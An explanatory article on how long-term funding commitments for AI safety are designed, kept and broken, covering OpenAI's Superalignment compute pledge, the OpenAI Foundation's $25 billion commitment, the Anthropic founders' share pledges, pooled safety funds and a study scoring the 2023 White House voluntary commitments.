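# Long-Term Funding Commitments for AI Safety: How They Are Designed, Kept and Broken

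## What a long-term funding commitment consists of

A long-term funding commitment for AI safety is a promise to provide money, or resources such as computing power, for safety work over a number of years. Safety work means research and precautions intended to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The funders are mostly governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models). Some related promises concern who pays after an accident. Often no court or agency can compel payment.

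Long-term funding for AI safety is hard to raise because the research also helps rivals who paid nothing for it. It is harder to sustain because the managers or ministers who promised the money may have left by the time it is due, and market conditions may have changed unexpectedly.

### Free-riding and time inconsistency

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a paper about training data, explains that AI safety invites free-riding because people can benefit from a safe system without paying, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Suppose a $10 million research project would spare each of five developers $4 million in expected losses, not counting the public's losses. If the developers split the cost equally, each pays $2 million and ends up $2 million better off. A developer that pays alone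 ends up $6 million worse off. Each does best if somebody else pays, but if all five wait for that, the research doesn't happen.

Customers correct some of the shortfall in safety investment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that buyers who care about safety will pay more for a safer product, so the remaining shortfall is mainly in protecting people who never bought it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that much of its value spills over to other firms. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the article argues for an insurance mandate.) Incentives can also differ between firms. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider may invest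 too little in safety because others keep part of the value it creates, while competition generally pushes the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

The argument that AI safety receives too little investment is well reasoned but mostly theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it reasoned from economic principles and other industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes much the same argument about harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and reports limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary measures work over the long term.

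The second difficulty would exist even for a developer with no rivals. A company that promises $50 million a year for ten years gets much of the benefit at once, in good press, easier hiring and perhaps a regulator that holds off. By year six it has already had those benefits, whether or not it keeps paying. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the company does best by making the promise now and breaking it when payment is due. The problem arises even if the chief executive and their values stay the same, and new managers, elections and bad markets add to it. The prospect of spoiling later dealings can hold the payer to its promise, as can terms that make default expensive from the outset.

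### The parts of a commitment

Those terms are easier to see in an example. Suppose a fictional developer, Northlake, promises to fund outside safety research for ten years.

| Part | What it settles | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Who owes the money | "Northlake, and any company that merges with it or buys its models, will pay." |
| Purpose | What the money is for | "The money supports research on keeping AI systems under human control, by groups that Northlake does not own." |
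| Base figure | The quantity from which the payment is calculated | "Each payment equals 1% of revenue in the latest audited annual accounts." |
| Payment schedule | When each payment falls due | "Payment falls due every 31 March from 2027 to 2036." |
| Indexation | How payments adjust automatically to prices, sales or another measure | "No payment may be lower than $10 million, and this floor rises each year with US consumer prices." |
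| Monitor | Who checks | "An auditor whom the recipients choose publishes the sum due and the sum paid by 30 June." |
| Penalty | What non-payment costs | "Northlake lodges $10 million with a bank. The recipients keep it if a payment is 90 days late." |
| Exit terms | How the payer may leave | "Northlake may withdraw on three years' written notice and pays in full until the notice expires." |

The parts of a commitment depend on one another. An auditor has nothing to check without a base figure and dates, and nobody can penalize a late payment without a record of it. Even a generous promise, if it binds only Northlake, might end when another company buys Northlake's models.

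The purpose clause is probably the hardest for the monitor to check. The monitor can count money, and can measure computing power ("compute") nearly as well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a theoretical study of how a developer might divide its compute, cites earlier work on how outsiders can detect and quantify compute and how cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, which makes models stronger, because legitimate safety research can also advance capability. A developer could satisfy a loose purpose clause by relabelling work it meant to do anyway.

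The schedule also matters in Gan's model, because safety knowledge reduces every later danger and so protects more the earlier it arrives. When safety compute is taken from compute that would otherwise serve customers, the best plan under the study's baseline assumptions therefore starts with a high ratio of safety compute to customer compute and lowers it over time. Northlake's flat 1% does not follow this pattern. The study's numbers describe a scenario built on judgments about risk, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. Gan also finds that, among the rules tested, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also speeds up capability.

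### Who can demand payment

Commitments to pay the same sum on the same dates can differ greatly in how binding they are. A target gives nobody a right to the money, so a government that aims to spend a certain share of national income on research owes nothing if it misses the target.

A pledge is a public promise to pay. If it is broken, people who relied on it can protest, or stop working for or buying from whoever made it, but they ordinarily have no straightforward claim to the money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* highlights the founders' non-binding pledges to "eventually" give away 80% of their shares, which set no deadline for a founder to miss.

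The same prospectus describes contracts, under which the other party can sue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists seven agreements for computing capacity and equipment worth $630 billion. About 70% of that is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, an amended filing put all its spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, of which about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. A young company in a volatile market can therefore commit itself years ahead when it wants something enough. Anthropic's suppliers can insist on firm terms because it needs what they sell, but researchers seeking grants don't have that leverage.

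A statutory levy is a charge imposed by law. A public authority demands it whether or not the payer consents, and late payers can face interest, fines or the seizure of assets. Its weakness is that the legislature can repeal it or let it lapse.

A treaty obligation binds states, and the other parties to the treaty can demand performance under international law. Enforcement is difficult, however, because no officer collects the money from an unwilling government, and international courts generally hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted their jurisdiction. A cloud provider with an ordinary commercial contract may be more likely to be paid than an international body with a treaty.

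International bodies often finance themselves through assessed contributions, payments that an agreed formula sets for each member. The formula for the United Nations regular budget is based largely on national income. The alternative is to let each member choose what to give. Only a payment with a set amount and date can turn into arrears, meaning money that is due and unpaid. A member that pays 90% of a large assessment is therefore in arrears, even if it gave far more than a member that volunteered a small sum and paid it in full.

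### Fixed sum, revenue share or profit share

Of all the parts of a commitment, the base figure can do the most damage without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose that at the start of 2025 Anthropic had promised $10 million a year for safety research. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue, which typically means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026), of about $1 billion at that time (Anthropic, 2025) and more than $47 billion in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The promised sum would have fallen from about 1% of run-rate revenue to about 0.02%, even if Anthropic had paid it in full.

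| Date | Annualised revenue | $10 million as a share of it | What 1% would yield per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | 1% | $10 million |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | 0.2% | $50 million |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | 0.11% | $90 million |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | 0.03% | $300 million |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | 0.02% | $470 million |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.01% | $810 million |

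In under two years the fixed sum goes from a noticeable expense to a negligible one for the company, even if it makes every payment in full and on time. Indexing the sum to consumer prices would hardly help, because at 3% inflation the $10 million becomes only $10.3 million after a year. The payment keeps pace with the company only if it is tied to the company's own growth.

Even "1% of revenue" can mean different amounts, depending on how revenue is measured. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reported from the prospectus that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion. One per cent of that is about $46 million, while 1% of the annualised figure at the end of the year is $90 million.

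A share of profit may yield nothing from a frontier developer for years, or ever, though it can look fairer because the company pays only when it is making money. Anthropic's operating losses were $551 million in 2023, $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express, so a share of operating profit would have yielded nothing in those years, while revenue grew more than a hundredfold. In the second quarter of 2026 the company made an operating profit of $974 million, of which 1% is $9.7 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue then rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion and the profit turned into a loss of $567 million, so the payment would have returned to zero in the company's best quarter for sales. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing capacity, but the costs also included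 $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges the company would have made an operating profit that quarter, so the cost of one kind of giving can eliminate the profit used to calculate another.

A commitment to give a share of profit also has to define profit, because a funder who can choose the definition after signing can largely choose the payment. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of convertible notes, which are debts that holders can exchange for shares, so the company's increase in value made its reported loss larger. The operating loss was $693 million. An adjusted measure, which leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions, showed a profit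 of $1.6 billion, and operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. A one per cent commitment would yield nothing if based on net or operating profit, $16 million if based on adjusted profit, $39 million if based on operating cash flow, and $163 million if based on revenue.

A revenue share falls due even when the company is losing money and relying on investors' capital, which is when managers will most want to stop paying. It also gives recipients a budget that can multiply within months or collapse, and research groups can't hire on that basis. Because a fixed sum lets them plan, Northlake's clause combines a revenue share with a guaranteed minimum, though the minimum would be the hardest part for the company to pay in a bad year.

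A promise of compute can also be either a share or a fixed amount. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share for safety doubles too. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20% of the compute it had secured to date, which is effectively a fixed amount even though it was stated as a percentage.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single kind of evidence is enough to show whether long-term funding commitments hold. The record of AI developers' own pledges is the most direct, but it is short, and much of it depends on what the companies choose to disclose. It can show that a particular payment arrived, or that nobody can prove it did, but it has too few cases to show which clause determined whether a pledge was kept.

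Game theorists can prove whether a payer with given payoffs does better by paying or defaulting. How well the proof applies to a real dispute depends on how accurate the assumed payoffs are, and nobody observes the real ones directly. Laboratory experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can add a deposit or a fine and hold the rest of the game constant. But their subjects usually play for small sums over an hour or two, so the results may not apply to a ten-year obligation that passes through three chief executives.

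Statistics on states and companies cover the long periods that experiments can't, but they suffer from selection. Payers often set their own targets, so a high success rate may mean only that the targets were easy. Histories of levies, settlements and liability pools (arrangements in which several operators jointly pay for damage that any one of them causes) can show what the payers in a single scheme did in the year when payment was a serious burden. They can't show what the payers would have done under different terms, and schemes that collapsed early tend to leave fewer records. Lawyers can work out which promises a court might enforce, but payment would also depend on someone bringing the case and on the developer still having the money.

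## What single AI developers have promised and delivered

The best-documented commitment by a single developer was OpenAI's promise of computing power, announced on 5 July 2023 alongside a research team called Superalignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words the promise in two ways. In the opening lines, which also introduce the team, the company says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it offers "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend.

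The team's plan depended on having a lot of compute. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wanted to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then run it at great scale on the alignment problem.

### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team, then about 25 people, and reassigned its members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said the team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

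According to these sources, OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. The team instead received a share of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips ("flex" compute) between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

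Five of the sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said compute was short from the start. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. If a team has to argue for promised resources every quarter, the promise does little more than support its argument.

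The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it, though Altman said OpenAI had never done so and was changing the terms. The sources' willingness to speak despite the risk makes their account somewhat more credible. Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

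In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team had worked with 1–2% of the company's compute, less than it was promised. Only OpenAI's allocation records could settle the figure. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the wider investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left to found their own AI companies.

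In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the promise as no less than a fifth of its secured compute, to be spent on AI safety over an unspecified number of years. It said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still upholding it. OpenAI had originally pledged the computing resources to superintelligence alignment over four years, so the letter broadened the purpose and dropped the end date.

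### How much 20% was

OpenAI and its critics can disagree about whether it kept the promise partly because the promise can be read in different ways. One dispute is whether the 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had when it made the promise or to whatever it would have as it grew. The phrase "secured to date" points fairly clearly to the first reading, and The Decoder read it that way at the time. But a South China Morning Post headline described the project as using a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and even Leike left out the date. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

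A second dispute is about how much the team would get each year. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The size of the promise depends heavily on these choices. The table illustrates this by setting OpenAI's compute in July 2023 at 100 units and assuming that capacity triples every year. It holds capacity steady within each year to keep the sums simple.

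| Year of the pledge | Total capacity | 20% of current capacity | 20% of the 2023 stock in every year | 20% of the 2023 stock spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| Second | 300 | 60 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| Third | 900 | 180 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 540 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) |

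Safety researchers would get forty times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. If capacity tripled every year from 100 units, it would reach 8,100 by July 2027, when the four years end, and 20 units would be about 0.25% of it. If capacity instead doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20 units would be about 0.08%.

By the same arithmetic, with capacity tripling each year, OpenAI would have had about 250 units after ten months. If the New Yorker's 1–2% refers to capacity at that time, the team had between 2.5 and 5 units. That is far below 20, but the upper end matches an even schedule of 5% a year. So the low figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The announcement set no deadline before 2027, so the company could have scheduled most of the compute for the last year and given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without missing a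 deadline.

The remaining dispute is about who should have received the compute. OpenAI has a point when it says the promise wasn't for one team alone. In the announcement, it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But in the letter, OpenAI interprets the promise too broadly. The announcement describes work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional, so the natural reading is that the 20% was for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did it.

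The difference could decide whether OpenAI meets the target. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports how much extra compute OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses, a figure that is easy to confuse with the 20% pledge. The company might need this monitoring even if it had promised nothing in 2023. If "AI safety" covers such monitoring, the old pledge becomes very easy to keep. If the monitoring applied to only a twentieth of the 2,700 units in the table's fourth year, the overhead would be 27 units, which is more than the whole 2023 commitment for that year.

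There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team didn't get what it had reason to expect. The evidence that OpenAI as a company has broken its literal promise is weaker, and in 2027 OpenAI could probably claim to have kept it without any outsider being able to refute that.

Promising compute to a named team makes the compute easier to count, but the company can disband the team. OpenAI did so again in 2026 with its preparedness team, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, and senior staff in other teams took over parts of its work. A promise to a team therefore needs a clause on who receives the resources if the team is disbanded.

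### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out that the foundation gave no time frame. In March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion over the next year, and at that pace the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

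The foundation had given away very little until then. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it made about $7.6 million in grants in 2024, including $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 the foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, nearly all of it through a programme for community groups.

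Giving rose sharply in 2026. In December, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* relayed press reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. If the reports are right, the foundation approved the full sum ahead of schedule but had yet to pay much of it. Some delay is normal, since funders often pay multi-year grants in instalments.

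It is less clear how much of this went to safety, because the $25 billion covers curing diseases as well as controlling AI, and the foundation could spend nearly all of it on health and still keep its promise. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million of the foundation's 2026 giving for community services, arts and local journalism, which have little to do with preventing AI catastrophes.

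The foundation can afford more. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The $25 billion is about 15% of that, and $1 billion is about 0.6%. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, so it is exempt from the US law that generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year. Under that rule, it would have to distribute more than $8 billion a year.

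The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also hard to spend. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. To pay the $25 billion it has promised, it will have to sell shares, borrow against them or collect dividends. If OpenAI's value slumped, the foundation would have less money to meet the same commitment.

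### The Anthropic founders' shares

The Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Because the pledges are a percentage of shares, their value grows with the company, unlike OpenAI's promise, which was tied to the compute it had in 2023. But the pledges have no deadline, so a founder who has given nothing after twenty years can still claim to be on track.

Anthropic's move to list its shares in 2026 made the pledges easier to keep but no more binding. A charity that receives shares in a private company may struggle to find a buyer. Once the shares trade publicly, the charity can sell them for cash, usually after an initial period in which insiders may not sell, so founders who want to give have less reason to wait.

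A stock market listing also makes some of a founder's giving public. US securities rules require directors, senior officers and very large shareholders of a listed company to report gifts of its shares within two business days. Founders outside these groups needn't report. Even a reported gift may go to a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants later, and the money can stay there for years. The filing would show that the founder no longer owned the shares, but not whether any money had reached safety researchers.

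Anthropic's own charitable spending is easier to track than its founders' pledges, because the company has to record its spending in its accounts, while the pledges are statements of intent. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching employees' donations.

### The call for a third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Safety spending would then rise with those budgets, which avoids the worst fault of OpenAI's pledge.

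If OpenAI's 20% had been a share of its compute as it grew, it would have been about three-fifths of what Bengio and colleagues asked for. But the pledge was a fixed amount, and with the company's capacity tripling every year, by 2027 it falls to less than a hundredth of what they asked for. The comparison is rough, because a research budget also pays for salaries and data. The OpenAI Foundation's billions can't be compared in this way because they come from a shareholder's assets and pay for outside work, much of it medical.

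The share of the budget spent on safety would also depend heavily on what a developer may count as safety. In 2023 OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, among its techniques for aligning AI. The same technique helped make ChatGPT a product people wanted to use. A company that counted all such work could get much of the way to a third without hiring another safety researcher, while one that counted only research with no commercial use might report a few per cent for much the same activities. The proposal is useful as a statement of scale, but it would need a definition of safety spending and an auditor before anyone could say a developer had fallen short.

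### Promises that the promiser can rewrite

A developer that finds a promise too expensive can change the text instead of breaking it. Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and links the company's precautions to how dangerous its models could be. The policy included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge, and Anthropic no longer undertakes to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Pausing would lose the company sales and market position, so the temptation to abandon the pledge is the same as with a funding commitment, even though a pause doesn't send money to anyone.

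Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If the most careful developer pauses while others continue, developers with weaker protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer study the most capable models. The argument is serious, and pausing alone might achieve nothing.

Critics can reply that the pledge was supposed to withstand exactly this competitive pressure. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing, so it hardly needs to promise that it will. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Rivalry between AI developers was no surprise in 2023, so if the pledge depended on what competitors did, Anthropic could have said so then. People deciding whether to work there or trust the company could then have given the promise less weight.

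Much of what a company gains from a voluntary pledge is goodwill, including that of potential recruits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Amodei asks them to tell the firms they turned down, and says those firms then take more interest in the practice. This is some evidence that companies can benefit from a reputation for good conduct, though it comes from an interested party. A company can also use a promise to attract recruits and change it after they join.

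Even if Anthropic is right about pauses, the critics are more persuasive about promises. A company may have good reasons to change course, but a commitment is worth little to others if it can be withdrawn as soon as those reasons appear. A notice period would have helped. Under the three-year exit clause in the Northlake example, a withdrawal announced in February 2026 would have left the old pledge in force until February 2029.

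By November Amodei was arguing that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Only Anthropic can say when it has reached that conclusion. In the same essay he proposed legislation that would require testing and auditing and limit the pace of development, so companies would no longer make some of these decisions themselves.

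A company can also undermine a promise without changing its wording, by signing a contract that conflicts with it. OpenAI's charter included a "merge-and-assist" clause, which said it would stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building human-level AI and help it instead. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account that Amodei, then at OpenAI, put this clause at the top of his safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal was closing, according to that account, he found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this. A promise to merge is much less reliable when an investor can veto the merger. OpenAI also removed the cap it had placed on its investors' profits.

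### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check cash grants better than other kinds of commitment. US charities file tax returns that list their larger domestic grants by recipient, so a reader can compare the OpenAI Foundation's promises with its payments and ask recipients whether the money came. But this information arrives late. The 2025 figures reached the press in December 2026, and by then the foundation had approved about 25 times as much in new grants.

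Compute is much harder to verify, because OpenAI supplies it and, as far as the public knows, keeps the only records. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says that long-term, foundational research takes up most of its compute and investment. In the same article, people close to OpenAI say that researchers outside language models were often refused computing credits or given too little to test their ideas. Both accounts could be true, since "foundational research" may consist mostly of work on language models. Chen's claim doesn't separate safety research from the rest, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI delivered on its 2023 pledge.

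OpenAI could probably report how much compute it has given to superintelligence alignment since July 2023, because it can closely track its chips by type of model. After early evidence in August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it moved the model to more secure computers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that, as a result, chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week and allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The episode also suggests that a compute pledge should specify how much compute safety work receives, because restricting one dangerous project may mostly shift its chips to other projects.

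Lawsuits sometimes reveal facts that companies don't volunteer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Such testimony is better evidence than an anonymous interview because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, but it covers only the issues raised in a lawsuit.

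Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, might do this more regularly. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. If their remit included compute budgets and they could publish their findings without the company's approval, they could compare a promised share with the internal records. They would still need a promise precise enough to test. An evaluator inside OpenAI in 2024 could have counted every chip that Superalignment used without being able to tell whether the team was owed 20 units that year, five, or none.

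## Shared funds and joint accords among AI developers and governments

When a developer promises compute to its own staff, only the developer has records of whether they received it. Contributions to a pooled fund, which collects money from several contributors and gives it to outside researchers, should be easier to verify because the fund's administrator can count what came in. Pooling could also reduce free-riding if each contributor pays on condition that the others do. The two prominent pooled funds for AI safety have both awarded grants, but neither has announced any obligation for its contributors to pay again.

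### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with support from the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association of AI developers. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's size at "$10 million+" and names eight contributors: four developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), three philanthropic bodies (Schmidt Sciences and the McGovern and Packard foundations) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum does not say how much each gave. The $1 million that OpenAI's nonprofit gave through the Meridian Institute in 2024 was probably part of OpenAI's share, since Meridian ran the fund at the time.

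These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $10 million every 80 minutes.

The fund announced its first grants in April 2024. A later call for proposals, on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), closed in January 2025. Meridian administered the fund at the time, and an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page described this administration as independent. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it would close, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum announced new grantees in December 2025.

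The Forum, the companies' own association, now handles money meant partly for independent tests of those companies' models. There is no sign that it has favoured its members, but applicants no longer have the protection of a separate administrator. A pooled fund therefore needs a clause on who takes over if its administrator closes, just as a promise to a team needs one on what happens if the team is disbanded.

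The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks in safety and security. It has not announced a replenishment, a periodic round in which contributors agree on a fund's money for the next several years. Under the public terms, contributors owe nothing after their first payment, so the fund stops when the money runs out unless someone volunteers more. New Forum members don't seem to owe the fund anything either. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 and can use the research, but the Forum doesn't name either as a contributor.

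### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, runs a larger fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026) reports that the fund reached more than £27 million in February 2026, after OpenAI added £5.6 million. Microsoft joined at the same time. Other partners include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Australian AI Safety Institute.

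By then the project had awarded grants to 60 research efforts in eight countries, and it planned to open a second round that summer. Grantees can also get computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists.

A second round of grants gives researchers another chance to apply, but it doesn't require new contributions, because the institute can run it with money it already has. OpenAI's £5.6 million pledge is more precise than most AI pledges because it specifies a sum and a recipient, so the institute could easily confirm that the money arrived. But the announcement mentions no later instalment from OpenAI or anyone else. The partners may have signed agreements that go further, but if they haven't, each is free to stop contributing.

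The government at the centre of the Alignment Project can add public money each year if ministers want to. The institute also tests the companies' models, so a company that stopped contributing would still have to deal with it. That might encourage companies to give again, but it could also make the institute reluctant to embarrass a donor. The contributors aren't entirely separate from the project's leadership. Its expert advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, alongside academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

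The two funds together come to less than $50 million at recent exchange rates. The OpenAI Foundation reportedly approved more than 20 times as much in eight months of 2026, though not all of it for safety. Large donors may prefer to give alone because they can choose the recipients and take all the credit.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

AI companies have made far more joint promises about their conduct than about funding. These promises show how well outsiders can monitor a commitment when nobody is assigned to do it.

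In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, report publicly on their limitations and label AI-generated images. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains no sums of money. The companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity" and to advance AI safety research, but a company could claim to have kept the research promise by hiring one more researcher. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering roughly the same issues came into force.

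Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two researchers each scored all 480 company-indicator pairs separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

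The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on this commitment. The study's abstract gives the average for it as 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. The scores for individual companies support the lower figure. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two that scored above zero can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

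The scores in this study are best understood as a measure of how much a company had disclosed that fitted its promises, so a zero doesn't mean that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, yet a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero on security. Some of the high scores are also misleading, because companies that made no audio or image models mostly got full marks for labelling such content. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. The scores also can't show whether the companies would have acted differently without the commitments.

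One indicator comes close to measuring funding. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and have documents indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Even with generous scoring, only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, had published enough to pass. OpenAI failed, although it had announced its 20% compute pledge for a different safety team in the same month that it signed the White House commitments.

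Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, which may have helped its members score higher. But its six members are among the largest developers, with plenty of staff to write reports, and they might have scored well without it. Membership also helped companies get one of the 30 points, for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but that can explain only about three percentage points of the gap.

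Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the design of the commitments, which were vague and had no monitoring mechanism. They suggest that six months after making such promises, companies should publish a report listing what they did for each one. The vagueness also made the promises harder to score than a promise to pay a stated sum by a stated date would have been. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 items, even after the team had turned the promises into yes-or-no questions.

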